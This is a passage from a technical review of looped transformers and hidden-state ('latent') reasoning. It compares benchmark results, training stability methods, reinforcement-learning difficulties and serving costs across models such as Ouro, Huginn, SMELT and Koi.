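Two passes through 3 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through 6 billion, so Nanbeige outperformed models that use more computation per token. But its developers also enlarged the training corpus, added more mathematics and code, and reworked the later training. They describe the loop's contribution only as a "significant capacity gain" and give no scores for an otherwise identical model without it. Nanbeige is therefore good evidence that a looped model can be competitive at practical work, but weak evidence that looping is the reason. It also still relies on text,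 and partway through post-training it wrote about 15,000 tokens per problem on a programming benchmark.

### Equal parameters and equal computation

These comparisons can mislead because looping saves parameters but not computation. *SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a 12-layer model that runs through its whole stack twice. It should perform better than an ordinary 12-layer model because it uses twice the computation. A 24-layer model needs about as much computation per token and as large a cache as the looped model, but it stores twice as many weights.

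The right comparison depends on what limits the developer. Comparing models with equal parameters is fair if the model must fit on a phone or laptop. But frontier developers are more often limited by training computation, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!*. They propose comparing a looped model with an ordinary model whose parameter count equals the looped model's parameters multiplied by its number of loops. By this rule, the larger Ouro should be compared with a 10.4-billion-parameter model, so partly matching 8-billion-parameter models looks unremarkable. For Huginn the rule gives 112 billion parameters, which is too many because fewer than half of Huginn's parameters are inside the loop.

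Ouro compares better on total training computation. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by the same rule Ouro used less than a third as much. But the two models trained on different data, and the last stages of Ouro's training concentrated on mathematics, code and worked solutions, which could explain much of its lead on MATH-500. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a review of the field, reports each result with its baseline and resources rather than ranking designs across such different settings.

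Looped models consistently outperform ordinary models with the same number of parameters. In *Parcae* (2026), a looped model with 770 million parameters came close to an ordinary one with 1.3 billion on a set of general language tasks. Across several sizes, looping lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 4.3% to 9.2%. The results in *How to Loop MoE* (2026) imply an improvement of about 6% from looping twice.

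With equal computation, ordinary dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) have usually done better. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measured the difference by training models that all applied the same number of layers, with some of those layers repeated instead of distinct. The results fit this formula:

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

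Here r is the number of loops. If the exponent were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if it were 0, repeating would be useless. At 0.46, running a block twice is worth about 1.4 separate blocks, and running it four times is worth about 1.9. Those runs take as much computation as two and four separate blocks, so looping gains less than adding new blocks for the same computation.

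Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Meta in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, using models with 300 million parameters. For about the same training computation, doubling the number of distinct layers gave better predictions than looping, even when each loop had its own small set of weights.

But Ekbote and colleagues also found that looping can work better than training on more text, which improves a model without making it larger but brings diminishing returns. They compared ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per parameter with two-loop models trained on 80. Across sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the looped models needed less computation to reach a given quality, though four loops gave a poorer return than two.

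This may explain why looping appeals to developers of small models. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained on more than 9,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the range that Ekbote and colleagues tested. At that point, training on more text probably adds little.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The result changes again for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which Gao and colleagues say are increasingly common at the frontier. Each layer of an MoE model holds many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore add parameters with hardly any extra computation per token, and so make up for the ones a looped model would otherwise lack.

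*SMELT* used this to keep computation per token, total parameters and cache size nearly equal at the same time. One of its looped models has 12 layers and repeats the middle six, so it applies 18 layers to each token. To offset the computation added by the six repeated layers, the researchers narrowed the hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. This removed parameters from every expert, so they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. Changes to the attention blocks kept the cache about the same size.

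When the comparison was repeated at four model sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, looped models reached the same loss (the average error in predicting text) with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation. If that held for a $500 million training run, it would save $34 million to $90 million.

Gao and colleagues report an advantage for looping at a similar scale. They compared their looped model, Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters with 2 billion active for each token, with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model. They matched the two on training time instead of computation. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more computation per token, but it stores fewer layers, which frees enough memory for the chips to process larger batches and work more efficiently. Training time would matter to a developer that pays for chips by the hour, though the efficiency gain depends on the hardware and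 software.

Several of these teams independently settled on two loops. *SMELT* tried three and four and found them worse. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two added little and made training slower and less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for using more than two, but some of its test runs with six or more loops failed partway through. An optimum of two would suit level 1 and gives no reason to expect a gradual increase from a few loops to thousands.

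Prediction error may also understate how much looping improves reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained tiny models to work out nested arithmetic expressions in a single pass, with no written steps. On the longest expressions, a model with 12 distinct layers got 34.8% right, while a model that ran three layers four times got 92.2% right with the same amount of computation. Looping did not similarly improve memory, as models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without it. In *SMELT*, looped models also beat ordinary ones on benchmarks by more than the difference in prediction error would predict, and looping reduced that error most on code. A developer who mainly wants better programming agents might therefore value looping more than the prediction error figures suggest.

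### Full-bandwidth transformers

All the looped models above, as their developers normally run them, are at level 1. The best evidence for level 2 comes from the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its top hidden state forward alongside each written token. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. For the first three-quarters of training, they trained the model as an ordinary transformer. They then ran each passage through it two or three times, shifting the hidden states along by one position between passes, so that the model learned to use them. This raised total training computation by 28% or 50%, depending on the schedule. When generating text, the finished model uses less than 1% more computation per token than an ordinary transformer does.

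Wang and colleagues tested the models on two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems after training them to follow instructions. Averaged over the four tests, the scores are:

| Model | Training computation, in billions of token passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 400 | 50.0 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, hidden path switched off | 600 | 49.9 |
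| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, hidden path in use | 600 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 52.4 |

The middle rows use the same weights, so the hidden path accounts for the two-point difference between them. Wang and colleagues estimate that the design helps overall about as much as training on roughly 1.5 times as much text. If it also took 1.5 times as much compute per training token, it would only match a standard model trained with the same total compute. The averages suggest it does slightly better than that, but the differences are small and each score comes from a single trained model. The design is more attractive to a developer that is running out of good text or expects to spend more on running the model than on training it.

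Before instruction tuning, the hidden path also often let the models reach answers with shorter written reasoning. The effect weakened after the models trained on worked solutions from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues suspect that imitating those solutions taught them to write out every step again, and suggest that training a model on its own outputs might preserve the shorter style. If so, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, could move a level 2 model some way towards level 3 without anyone deciding that it should.

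### How far the results carry to frontier scale

The table sorts the main results for looping and latent feedback by what the researchers held equal.

| Held equal | Study and models | Outcome against an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | Geiping and colleagues, 3.5 billion parameters | Win: 9.0% against 1.8% on GSM8K |
| Parameters and data | *Parcae*, up to 1.3 billion | Win: perplexity 4.3% to 9.2% lower |
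| Neither parameters, computation nor data | Zhu and colleagues, 2.6 billion; *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, 3 billion | Wins on many benchmarks, but the loop's share is unknown |
| Computation per token | *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, dense, up to 1.6 billion | Loss |
| Training computation, against more layers | Ekbote and colleagues, dense, 300 million | Loss |
| Training computation, against more text | Ekbote and colleagues, dense, up to 1 billion | Win with two loops |
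| Training computation, approximately | Wang and colleagues, 1 billion | Tie or narrow win |
| Training time | Gao and colleagues, MoE, 20 billion | Win |
| Computation per token, parameters and cache | *SMELT*, MoE, up to 54 billion | Win: 6.8% to 18.0% less computation |

*SMELT* is the most relevant to a frontier developer, since it used MoE models and the strictest controls. It found that the loss of looped models falls faster as computation grows, so the saving should increase with size. But its largest models activate only about 1.6 billion parameters per token and trained on about 215 billion tokens. Training one took around 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Nanbeige's small model took about 500 times as much computation to train, and frontier models take far more. A developer would need larger tests of its own before relying on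 the trend, although a company that trains frontier models can easily afford them.

The controlled comparisons also mostly measure pretraining, while frontier models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning on long tasks. Wang and colleagues went as far as instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and got no significant improvement, partly because of problems with their software. An advantage of about 10% in pretraining could grow or disappear during later training, and none of these experiments compared matched models all the way through it.

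The evidence for level 2 is even thinner. Wang and colleagues used models with only 1 billion parameters in what they consider the largest pretraining experiment of its kind. Researchers are also still changing the basic design. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by letting each part of the stack draw on the previous token's deeper layers.

Level 3 would require replacing much longer written reasoning than Coconut did. The solutions Coconut replaced on GSM8K averaged 25 tokens, and six continuous thoughts recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of writing them. Nanbeige uses 15,000 tokens per programming problem, 600 times as many. To do without them, a model would have to keep its hidden reasoning accurate over a much longer problem, with no written tokens to correct it along the way.

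## Engineering reports: what makes these models hard to train

Training a model to use a hidden step requires calculating how a change in that step would have changed the prediction. In an ordinary transformer, this calculation covers one pass through the layers. With looping or continuous thoughts, it covers many repetitions of the same layers, which can make training unstable, increase memory use or leave the early steps with almost no training signal.

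### Gradients over many steps

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the error in a prediction and works backwards through the steps that produced it. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by a factor that reflects how strongly the step's output depends on its input. The gradient that reaches the first of N steps is therefore a product:

gradient at the first step = gradient at the last step × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

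Over 32 steps, the gradient grows about 21-fold if every factor is 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.03 of its original size if every factor is 0.9. Exploding gradients cause wild changes to the weights, and training may collapse. When gradients vanish, the early steps barely learn.

In a real model each factor is a matrix, which can stretch a vector in some directions and shrink it in others, but the effects compound in the same way. Ordinary deep transformers have this problem too, and they control it partly with residual connections, which keep the factors close to 1 by adding each block's output to the hidden state instead of replacing the state. Looping makes the problem harder to control because every repetition uses the same weights, so any tendency to stretch or shrink is repeated too.

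If each loop multiplies the gradient by 1.1, two loops change it by only 21%, so bounded looping (level 1) can largely avoid the problem. Over 1,000 steps, the average factor would have to stay within about 0.23% of 1 to keep the gradient from changing more than tenfold. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that researchers have known for 30 years that recurrence and depth often amplify the variance of gradients, and infers that they would have found an easy solution by now if one existed. That inference is fairly strong for training long hidden chains from end to end, which long opaque recurrence (level 2) and replacement of the CoT (level 3) might require.

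Developers can also clip gradients, which means scaling down any that exceed a set size. Geiping and colleagues did this for Huginn, and Zhu and colleagues did it for Ouro. Clipping limits the damage from exploding gradients, but it can't restore gradients that have vanished.

### Memory and truncated backpropagation

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of loops even though the number of weights stays the same. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, peak memory for an MoE model with 350 million parameters rose from 12.5 GiB at three loops to 19.3 GiB at twelve. Developers can save memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest, but this takes extra computation.

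Truncated backpropagation limits memory use and compounding. The model runs all its loops forwards, but training backpropagates through only the last few. Huginn averaged 32 loops during training and sometimes ran many more, but Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight. Over eight loops, factors of 1.1 and 0.9 compound to only 2.1 and 0.43, and memory use no longer depends on the total number of loops. Huginn's first layers, the prelude, still received gradients at every training step because their output feeds into every loop.

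When training backpropagates through only the later loops, the gradients don't reflect how the earlier loops affected the result. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* measured the effect by backpropagating through only the second half of the loops. This saved about 30% of the computation per token, which allowed training on more text, and the models predicted text better. But each loop became less useful. The exponent in the study's formula for effective parameters fell to 0.38, from 0.45 in a fit to the same smaller runs. By that formula, running a block eight times was equivalent to about 2.2 separate blocks instead of 2.6.

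The better predictions therefore came from extra text and wider models, and wider models take more compute to run. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have missed the weaker loops. Truncation is especially bad for two-loop models, because only the second loop then receives a direct gradient.

*Looping Beyond Twice* reports better results from a different kind of truncation. The method divides the loops into segments of up to three, has the model predict the next token at the end of each segment, and trains each segment on its own prediction, so early loops also get a direct training signal. Peak memory stayed near 12.6 GiB up to twelve loops, and training time at twelve loops fell from 26.1 to 12.6 hours. At nine loops, segments worked well on a model that had trained badly with full backpropagation.

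This works well if each loop refines a guess about the next token. It seems less suited to a long hidden chain of reasoning, where an early step might store a result that only becomes useful hundreds of steps later. No gradient crosses between segments, so training cannot adjust the early step based on how useful its result was in a later segment.

### Failed runs at Huginn and Ouro

Geiping and colleagues had enough computing time for only one large run. In their small models, every method of normalisation (rescaling hidden states to keep their size under control) had worked. At full size, the first attempt soon stalled. Each loop made the hidden states of different tokens more alike, until every token in a passage had nearly the same state.

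The second attempt rearranged the normalisation layers, scaled the embeddings and added a learned matrix to combine the loop's state with the original input. The hidden states again became almost identical at first, but the model recovered after about 150 training steps. However, it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32, because early in training it had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop.

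The third attempt went back to the first arrangement of normalisation layers, kept the learned matrix and cut the peak learning rate to a tenth of its value in the first run. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. This run continued for another 750 billion tokens without notable interruptions or sudden jumps in the loss. The second failure may worry a developer more than the first, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text while its loops remain useless. To find this out, the developer has to test the model with different numbers of loops.

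Ouro's developers had trouble with far fewer loops. They began with eight and saw spikes in the loss and oscillating gradients, which they suspected came from gradients compounding through the repetitions. They cut the number to four after the first 3 trillion tokens. They also doubled the batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, from 4 million to 8 million tokens, since larger batches give steadier gradients. They found that looped models needed lower learning rates than ordinary models of the same size, but they lacked the resources to search for the best rate and chose a cautious one.

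Results from the larger Ouro model suggest that repetition caused more trouble than depth. Its developers duplicated the original 24 layers to get 48. Four loops through 48 layers apply 192 layers to each token, as many as eight loops through 24. The new arrangement trained stably, although the other changes may have helped.

### Stability methods from 2026

Work published in 2026 explains some of these failures and offers fixes that are cheap to apply. *Parcae* treats the loop as a dynamical system, with a simplified update rule:

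next state = A × current state + B × input

This leaves out the attention and MLP blocks, but the matrix A alone can make the hidden state explode. If repeated multiplication by A stretches some vector, the hidden state can grow with every loop. Earlier designs either fixed the stretching factor at 1 or left it unconstrained during training. In the experiments, the learned factor was 1 or more in runs that diverged and below 1 in successful runs. *Parcae* constructs A so that the factor is always below 1.

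The researchers compared the models at five learning rates, the highest of which was five times the lowest. The basic looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, the version with extra normalisation at the two lowest, and *Parcae* at all five. In larger runs, the loss still jumped late in training, sometimes after 170,000 updates, until the researchers also normalised the input to the loop. They tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so a frontier developer would still have to check for late failures at its own scale.

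Training can also become unstable because a looped layer's contributions to the hidden state add up faster than those of separate layers. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate layers start training with unrelated random weights, so their contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. Their total grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers. A looped layer uses the same weights each time, so its contributions point in similar directions and their total grows in proportion to the number of loops. By this estimate, 64 separate layers add about eight times as much as one layer, while one layer looped 64 times adds about 64 times as much.

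Their fix divides each contribution by the number of loops and leaves the learning rate alone. They prove that this is the only stable choice that still lets the model learn at full speed, though the complete proof covers only simplified linear networks. In language models, the learning rate that worked best on the smallest model remained best at up to eight loops and 384 applied layers. Without the rule, the best learning rate changes with the number of loops. This matters because frontier developers tune such settings on small models, then use them in a large run that is too expensive to repeat.

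*Looping Beyond Twice* found another way MoE models can fail. The router, which picks the experts for each token, tends to pick nearly the same ones on every loop, so further loops add computation but little variety. The researchers gave each loop its own router, scaled down each layer's contribution, and fed the original embedding back in at the start of each loop. Without the embedding step, perplexity at nine loops rose from 18.6 to 26.1. With the full recipe, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained stably at nine loops. At roughly equal computation, a 700-million-parameter model did best with five loops, so earlier work's preference for two loops may partly reflect weak training methods.

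### How many loops are worth training

Even if training becomes more stable, extra loops may not be worth the computation they require. *Parcae* is fairly optimistic about this for models of fixed size. It finds that the best number of loops rises in proportion to training computation to the power of 0.40, so ten times the computation would justify about 2.5 times as many loops. But the experiments used models of 140 and 370 million parameters, and a frontier developer can use extra computation to train a larger model instead.

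Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that the benefit levels off. Their formula for an ordinary dense model is:

effective parameters = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N is the number of parameters, N_loop is how many of them are inside the loop, and R is the number of loops. The gain is zero with one loop and approaches a maximum of κ₁ × N_loop as R increases, where κ₁ is a fitted constant. The constant κ₂ sets how quickly the gain approaches that maximum.

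The Meta researchers fitted this formula and two rivals to models with up to eight loops, then used each to predict the loss at sixteen. The typical error was 0.009 for their formula, 0.031 for one in which the gain keeps growing as a power of the number of loops, and 0.257 for one in which every loop adds the same amount. This is good evidence that returns fall quickly within that range, but results up to sixteen loops can't establish a ceiling on the gains from thousands.

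The formula's ceiling is higher for MoE models because each loop can send a token to different experts. In a test with over a trillion training tokens, a looped MoE model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks, using the same training computation. Improving the loop itself can also raise the returns. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, carrying two parallel streams of hidden states between loops raised the exponent from 0.45 to 0.65, making four loops worth about 2.4 blocks instead of 1.9. These findings favour level 1, perhaps with more than two loops, but they don't give developers a reason to pretrain a model with hundreds of loops.

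### Passing hidden states from token to token

A looped transformer can still process every token in a passage at once during training, which is the main advantage of ordinary pretraining. The second loop at each position depends on results from the first loop at that position and from earlier positions at the same stage, so the model can finish the first loop for the whole passage, then the second, and so on. Two loops double the length of the calculation, whether the passage has ten tokens or 100,000.

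Feeding a hidden state from one token to the next removes this advantage. To process token 500, the model needs the final hidden state of token 499, which depends on that of token 498, so it has to process the passage in order even though the text already exists. *13 Arguments* describes this as a trade-off between parallel training and forward passes that can compute more. Training a looped model with a shared cache would raise the same difficulty, because the first loop on each token reads results from the last loop on earlier tokens.

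Processing many passages in parallel helps only up to a point. A batch of 60 million tokens contains about 14,600 passages of 4,096 tokens. An ordinary model can process all 60 million tokens at once, but a model that must go through each passage in order can process only one token per passage, or about 14,600 at a time. That is very little work for a cluster with tens of thousands of chips.

The full-bandwidth transformer largely avoids this problem by replacing thousands of sequential passes with two or three parallel runs through each passage, which raise training computation by at most 50%. But during training a result could travel through only two or three passes in hidden form, while in use the chain can be as long as the text, so the model has to learn from short chains how to handle long ones. The results at 1 billion parameters are encouraging, but they don't show that the model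 can carry out a long argument in hidden form.

Coconut avoids sequential pretraining by teaching an already pretrained transformer to use continuous thoughts. Huginn can gain a link between tokens without any further training. When Geiping and colleagues started its loops from the previous token's final state instead of a random vector, the model needed one or two fewer loops on average before its predictions settled. A company could therefore pretrain a level 1 model in parallel and add a level 2 path later, though this small saving does not show that the model can do long hidden reasoning.

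### Depth and the length of a training run

Even when a model processes all tokens in parallel, it has to run its layers in order. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why this limits the size of a training run. The model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, so the shortest possible run takes the minimum time per batch times the number of batches. Adding chips speeds up the work within a layer, but each operation has a minimum delay for starting the calculation and passing the results between chips.

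Epoch AI put this delay at about 13.7 microseconds per matrix multiplication for chips in one server. A layer has four multiplications in a row and training passes through it forwards and backwards, so each layer adds at least 8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds per batch. The table applies this figure to a 94-layer model trained on 30 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million tokens split into passages of 4,096 tokens. The table includes only the unavoidable delays, and real runs take much longer.

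| Design | Layers in sequence, per batch | Minimum delay over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 94 | 1.4 hours |
| Whole stack looped twice | 188 | 2.9 hours |
| Whole stack looped 32 times | 3,008 | 46 hours |
| Hidden states passed from token to token, in strict order | 385,024 | 245 days |

Bounded looping adds negligible delay at this scale. Strict token-by-token training would take longer than the six months or so that frontier runs usually last, even without counting the time for arithmetic. With passages of 131,072 tokens, it would take at least 21 years. A developer that wants level 2 therefore has to use an approximation in pretraining or add the hidden path later.

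The limit becomes more important as runs grow. If delays already filled the available time, doubling the depth would halve the number of batches the model could process. Larger batches could make up for this, but beyond a critical size they bring sharply diminishing returns. *13 Arguments* therefore describes a trade-off between deeper passes and the amount of training data, although a deeper model might learn enough extra from each example to outweigh the loss of data.

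Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that delays would prevent training runs above about 10³¹ operations from finishing within three months. Moving data between and within chips would start to waste capacity at a much smaller scale, about 10²⁸ operations, which they expected developers to reach in about three years. The paper suggests making models wider and shallower, whereas looping makes them effectively deeper.

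But looping does reduce some of the data movement. When many groups of chips train copies of a model, each group must exchange about two numbers per parameter for every batch. A model that loops 47 layers twice has roughly half as many parameters as one with 94 separate layers, so it needs about half of this traffic for the same arithmetic. Geiping and colleagues list less communication among the advantages of their design. For a frontier developer in 2026 or 2027, this reduction could matter more than the added delay.

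### Reinforcement learning

Common reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the scores. In simplified form, each token changes the weights as follows:

update ∝ (score of this attempt − average score) × gradient of log(probability of the token)

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens in successful attempts and lowers that of tokens in poor ones. A continuous thought has no such probability to adjust, because the model doesn't sample it from a list of alternatives.

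Training can still adjust the hidden steps indirectly, because the written tokens that follow have probabilities and gradients can flow back from them, though this makes training less stable and uses more memory. Exploration is harder to recover. If a model samples nothing until it starts to write, every attempt at a problem contains the same hidden steps, so comparing attempts can't show whether different steps would have worked better. A developer could add random noise to each vector, which would give it a probability, but random changes to thousands of numbers would probably seldom produce a sensible alternative line of reasoning.

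Looped models that write a CoT avoid this problem because they still sample every token. Ouro's difficulties came instead from its gate, which can stop the loops early on easy tokens. The standard software for fast text generation is designed for every token to take the same path. Zhu and colleagues tried generating with all four loops, then working out where the gate would have stopped and training on the results up to that loop. The updates were therefore based on a different depth from the one that produced the tokens, and performance did not improve.

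Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of loops at four for both generation and training. Training ran normally, but the model still did no better than before. They think such small models may have had little left to gain after training on 8.3 million worked examples. The second attempt is therefore not evidence that looping itself prevents reinforcement learning. A developer using a fixed number of loops would avoid the mismatch that spoiled the first attempt.

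Reinforcement learning could also make hidden recurrence more attractive. Language models already have to generate tokens in order during reinforcement learning, so passing hidden states forward as well slows them down little. *13 Arguments* makes this case and adds that post-training usually scores whole answers instead of individual tokens. As post-training takes a larger share of the budget, the loss of parallelism in pretraining matters less to the total cost. If recurrence made pretraining 50% more expensive and left post-training unchanged, the total would rise by almost 50% for a developer that spends 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, but by 25% for one that spends the same on both. Adding the hidden path only after pretraining would avoid the extra pretraining cost.

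However, this argument overlooks the work of computing the update. Once the attempts are finished, an ordinary transformer can process all their tokens in parallel. A recurrent model would have to go through them in order again to get exact gradients. It could restore the parallelism by reusing the hidden states saved during generation as fixed inputs, but then no gradient would pass from one token's hidden state to the one before. Training would improve how the model uses its hidden states without directly teaching it to produce more useful ones.

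This compromise could probably work for a level 2 model that keeps a written CoT, because its tokens still have probabilities and vary between attempts. At level 3, training would have to improve thousands of hidden steps using little more than a score for the final answer. Growth in post-training therefore strengthens the case for adding a hidden path beside the text much more than the case for removing the text.

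## Cost accounting: tokens, latency and memory in service

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. Looping uses more resources per token but may reduce the number of tokens an answer needs. The net effect can differ for computation, waiting time and memory.

### What a developer pays for

A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), which accounts for much of the wait before the first token, and then generates the reply one token at a time (decoding). At each decoding step, the chip does arithmetic in every layer and reads the weights and the KV cache from memory. When a chip serves a single user, reading the weights often takes much longer than the arithmetic, so its computing units are partly idle.

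Developers reduce this waste by batching. The chip advances many users' replies by one token in the same step, so one reading of the weights serves all of them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, model the time for one loop as:

time = δ + γ × (tokens in the batch) + α × (tokens of context)

Here δ is the time needed to read the weights, γ is the computing time per token in the batch, and α is the time to read the cached results for one earlier token. While δ dominates, adding users adds little time. Beyond a certain batch size, the other two terms dominate and the time grows roughly in proportion to the batch. Batching can't spread the time spent reading the cache across users, because each user has a separate one.

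*LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B, the smaller of the two Ouro models, reads its 2.5 GB of weights four times per decoding step, once for each loop. Its cache takes 768 KiB per token, four times as much as an unlooped model with the same layers. A user with 8,192 tokens of context therefore needs 6.4 GB of cache, more than twice the size of the weights.

With one such user, the chip reads about 16.5 GB to produce a token. At the batch size that gave the highest throughput, the cache made up 84% of the bytes read. That implies about eight users and 7.7 GB per token, roughly half the amount read with one user.

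### The break-even rule

Suppose a model runs a share f of its layers r times and the rest once. If all layers cost the same, then compared with a single pass:

cost per token = 1 + f(r − 1)

Looping saves computation only if it shortens the CoT by more than this factor.

| Layers looped | Cost per token | A 10,000-token CoT must shrink below |
|---|---|---|
| Half, twice | 1.5 | 6,667 tokens |
| All, twice | 2 | 5,000 tokens |
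| Half, four times | 2.5 | 4,000 tokens |
| All, four times (Ouro) | 4 | 2,500 tokens |
| Half, 32 times (Huginn) | 16.5 | 606 tokens |

All rows except the last are typical of bounded looping (level 1). The baseline is the same model without loops. A looped model uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with a separate layer for each layer pass, so any reduction in the number of tokens would save computation compared with that model.

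The same rule gives a first estimate of latency, because loops normally run one after another. If an unlooped model generates 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token CoT takes 200 seconds. Looping half the layers four times slows the model to 20 tokens per second, so it can generate only 4,000 tokens in the same time.

The same calculation applies to memory if each loop keeps its own cache and the looped half of the model contains half of the attention blocks. The cache then grows 2.5 times as fast, so after 4,000 tokens it is as large as an unlooped model's cache after 10,000. Each new token requires reading the cached results for all the earlier ones, so the total amount read grows with the square of the length. The looped model therefore reads as much over about 6,300 tokens as the unlooped model does over 10,000 (2.5 × n² = 10,000²). When cache reads dominate and the prompt is short, cutting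 the CoT by 37% would be enough to offset the looping.

Long prompts make it harder for looping to save computation, because looping increases the computation per prompt token without making the prompt shorter. With a 4,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token CoT, the unlooped model processes 14,000 tokens. A looped model that uses 2.5 times as much computation per token can process only 5,600 tokens with the same computation, which leaves 1,600 for the CoT. If the prompt is longer than about 6,700 tokens, even removing the CoT entirely would not save computation. A programming agent that reads several files could easily exceed that length.

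Developers can avoid some of this cost by keeping the cache for text that a conversation will use again, but larger caches fill the available memory sooner. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, ran Ouro on recorded sessions from a programming agent. With 32 sessions at once, Ouro could reuse stored results for 79.5% of the prompt tokens. With 64, the caches no longer fitted in memory and the share fell to 24.8%.

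### How much looping shortens the text

Two small models from the chip company NVIDIA provide the best test of the rule. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces Koi-4B, which has 52 layers and can run 24 of them between one and four times. The rule predicts that each token takes 1.46 times as much computation with two loops as with one, and 2.38 times as much with four. The measured decoding times rose somewhat less, to 1.36 and 2.06 times the single-loop time, probably because some of the work in each step happens outside the layers.

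Across eight benchmarks, Koi generated an average of 22% fewer tokens with two loops than with one, and 33% fewer with four. But each token took longer, so decoding time per attempt rose by about 6% with two loops and 40% with four. The results differed widely between tasks. The times in this table are each benchmark's token count multiplied by the measured time per token, scaled so that one loop equals 1.

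| Benchmark | Tokens, one loop | Tokens, two loops | Time, two loops | Tokens, four loops | Time, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 154,205 | 96,979 | 0.86 | 78,506 | 1.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 215,788 | 146,397 | 0.92 | 107,927 | 1.03 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 35,543 | 27,169 | 1.04 | 22,905 | 1.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28,907 | 29,766 | 1.40 | 28,187 | 2.01 |

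Two loops saved time on the two longest tasks but barely changed the amount of text on Humanity's Last Exam. Koi's success rate on Terminal-Bench also rose from 12.1% with one loop to 28.0% with four, so the decoding time per solved task fell by more than half.

*Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that loops 40 of its 72 layers. With four loops, the model wrote 1.3 to 2.5 times fewer tokens on four agentic benchmarks. Each token takes 2.67 times as much computation by the rule, so computation per attempt rose by about 7% in the best case and doubled in the worst.

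These results are weaker evidence for a frontier developer than they seem. An agent that gets stuck keeps writing, and Koi's token counts include replies that ran into the output limit. Some of the shortening may come from a better model getting stuck less often, and a larger ordinary model might write less for the same reason. Neither team compared its finished model with an unlooped one that used equal computation. Ladhak and colleagues chose a small dense model because they think looping matters most on devices with limited memory, whereas a frontier developer has data centres.

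### Shrinking and sharing the cache

*Looped Transformers* gives the size of the cache when every loop keeps its own results. For one token it comes to:

numbers stored = 2 × (attention layers in the loop) × (number of loops) × (width of the stored vectors)

Developers can reduce any of these terms. Ouro's cache is unusually large because the model uses an older form of attention with wide stored vectors. Koi has only six attention layers and narrower vectors, so even with four loops its cache takes 60 KiB per token, less than a tenth of Ouro's. With 128K tokens of context, four loops raise Koi's cache from 3.0 to 7.5 GiB, the same factor of 2.5 as in the worked example.

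Another option is to store the numbers less precisely. LoopKV measures how much compression harms each layer in each loop, then assigns that layer 4-bit storage, 2-bit storage or reuse of the final loop's results. On Ouro-1.4B, it handled eight times as many requests within a set time limit as uncompressed storage did. Uniform 4-bit compression, which also works for ordinary models, achieved about half of that, so only the remaining factor of about two is specific to looping.

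Sharing one cache between the loops removes the growth. Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, reported almost no loss in accuracy when all loops read the last loop's results, but this doesn't hold for long reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues let the version of Ouro trained for reasoning write up to 8,000 tokens, sharing the cache this way lowered its MATH-500 score by 44.4 points. Zhu and colleagues had tested the base model on short solutions and kept separate caches for the prompt, so the shared results probably had less influence on the answer.

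*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains why some models tolerate sharing a KV cache across loops and others don't. If the number of loops varies at random during training, the hidden states tend to settle towards a fixed point, so the final loop's results resemble those of earlier loops. Two of the models tested had been trained this way and still failed, because sharing introduced an error in the first layer of the first loop. The paper corrects this with a short extra round of training in which the first loop also learns to predict the next token from the final loop's cache. Afterwards, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the same with or without sharing.

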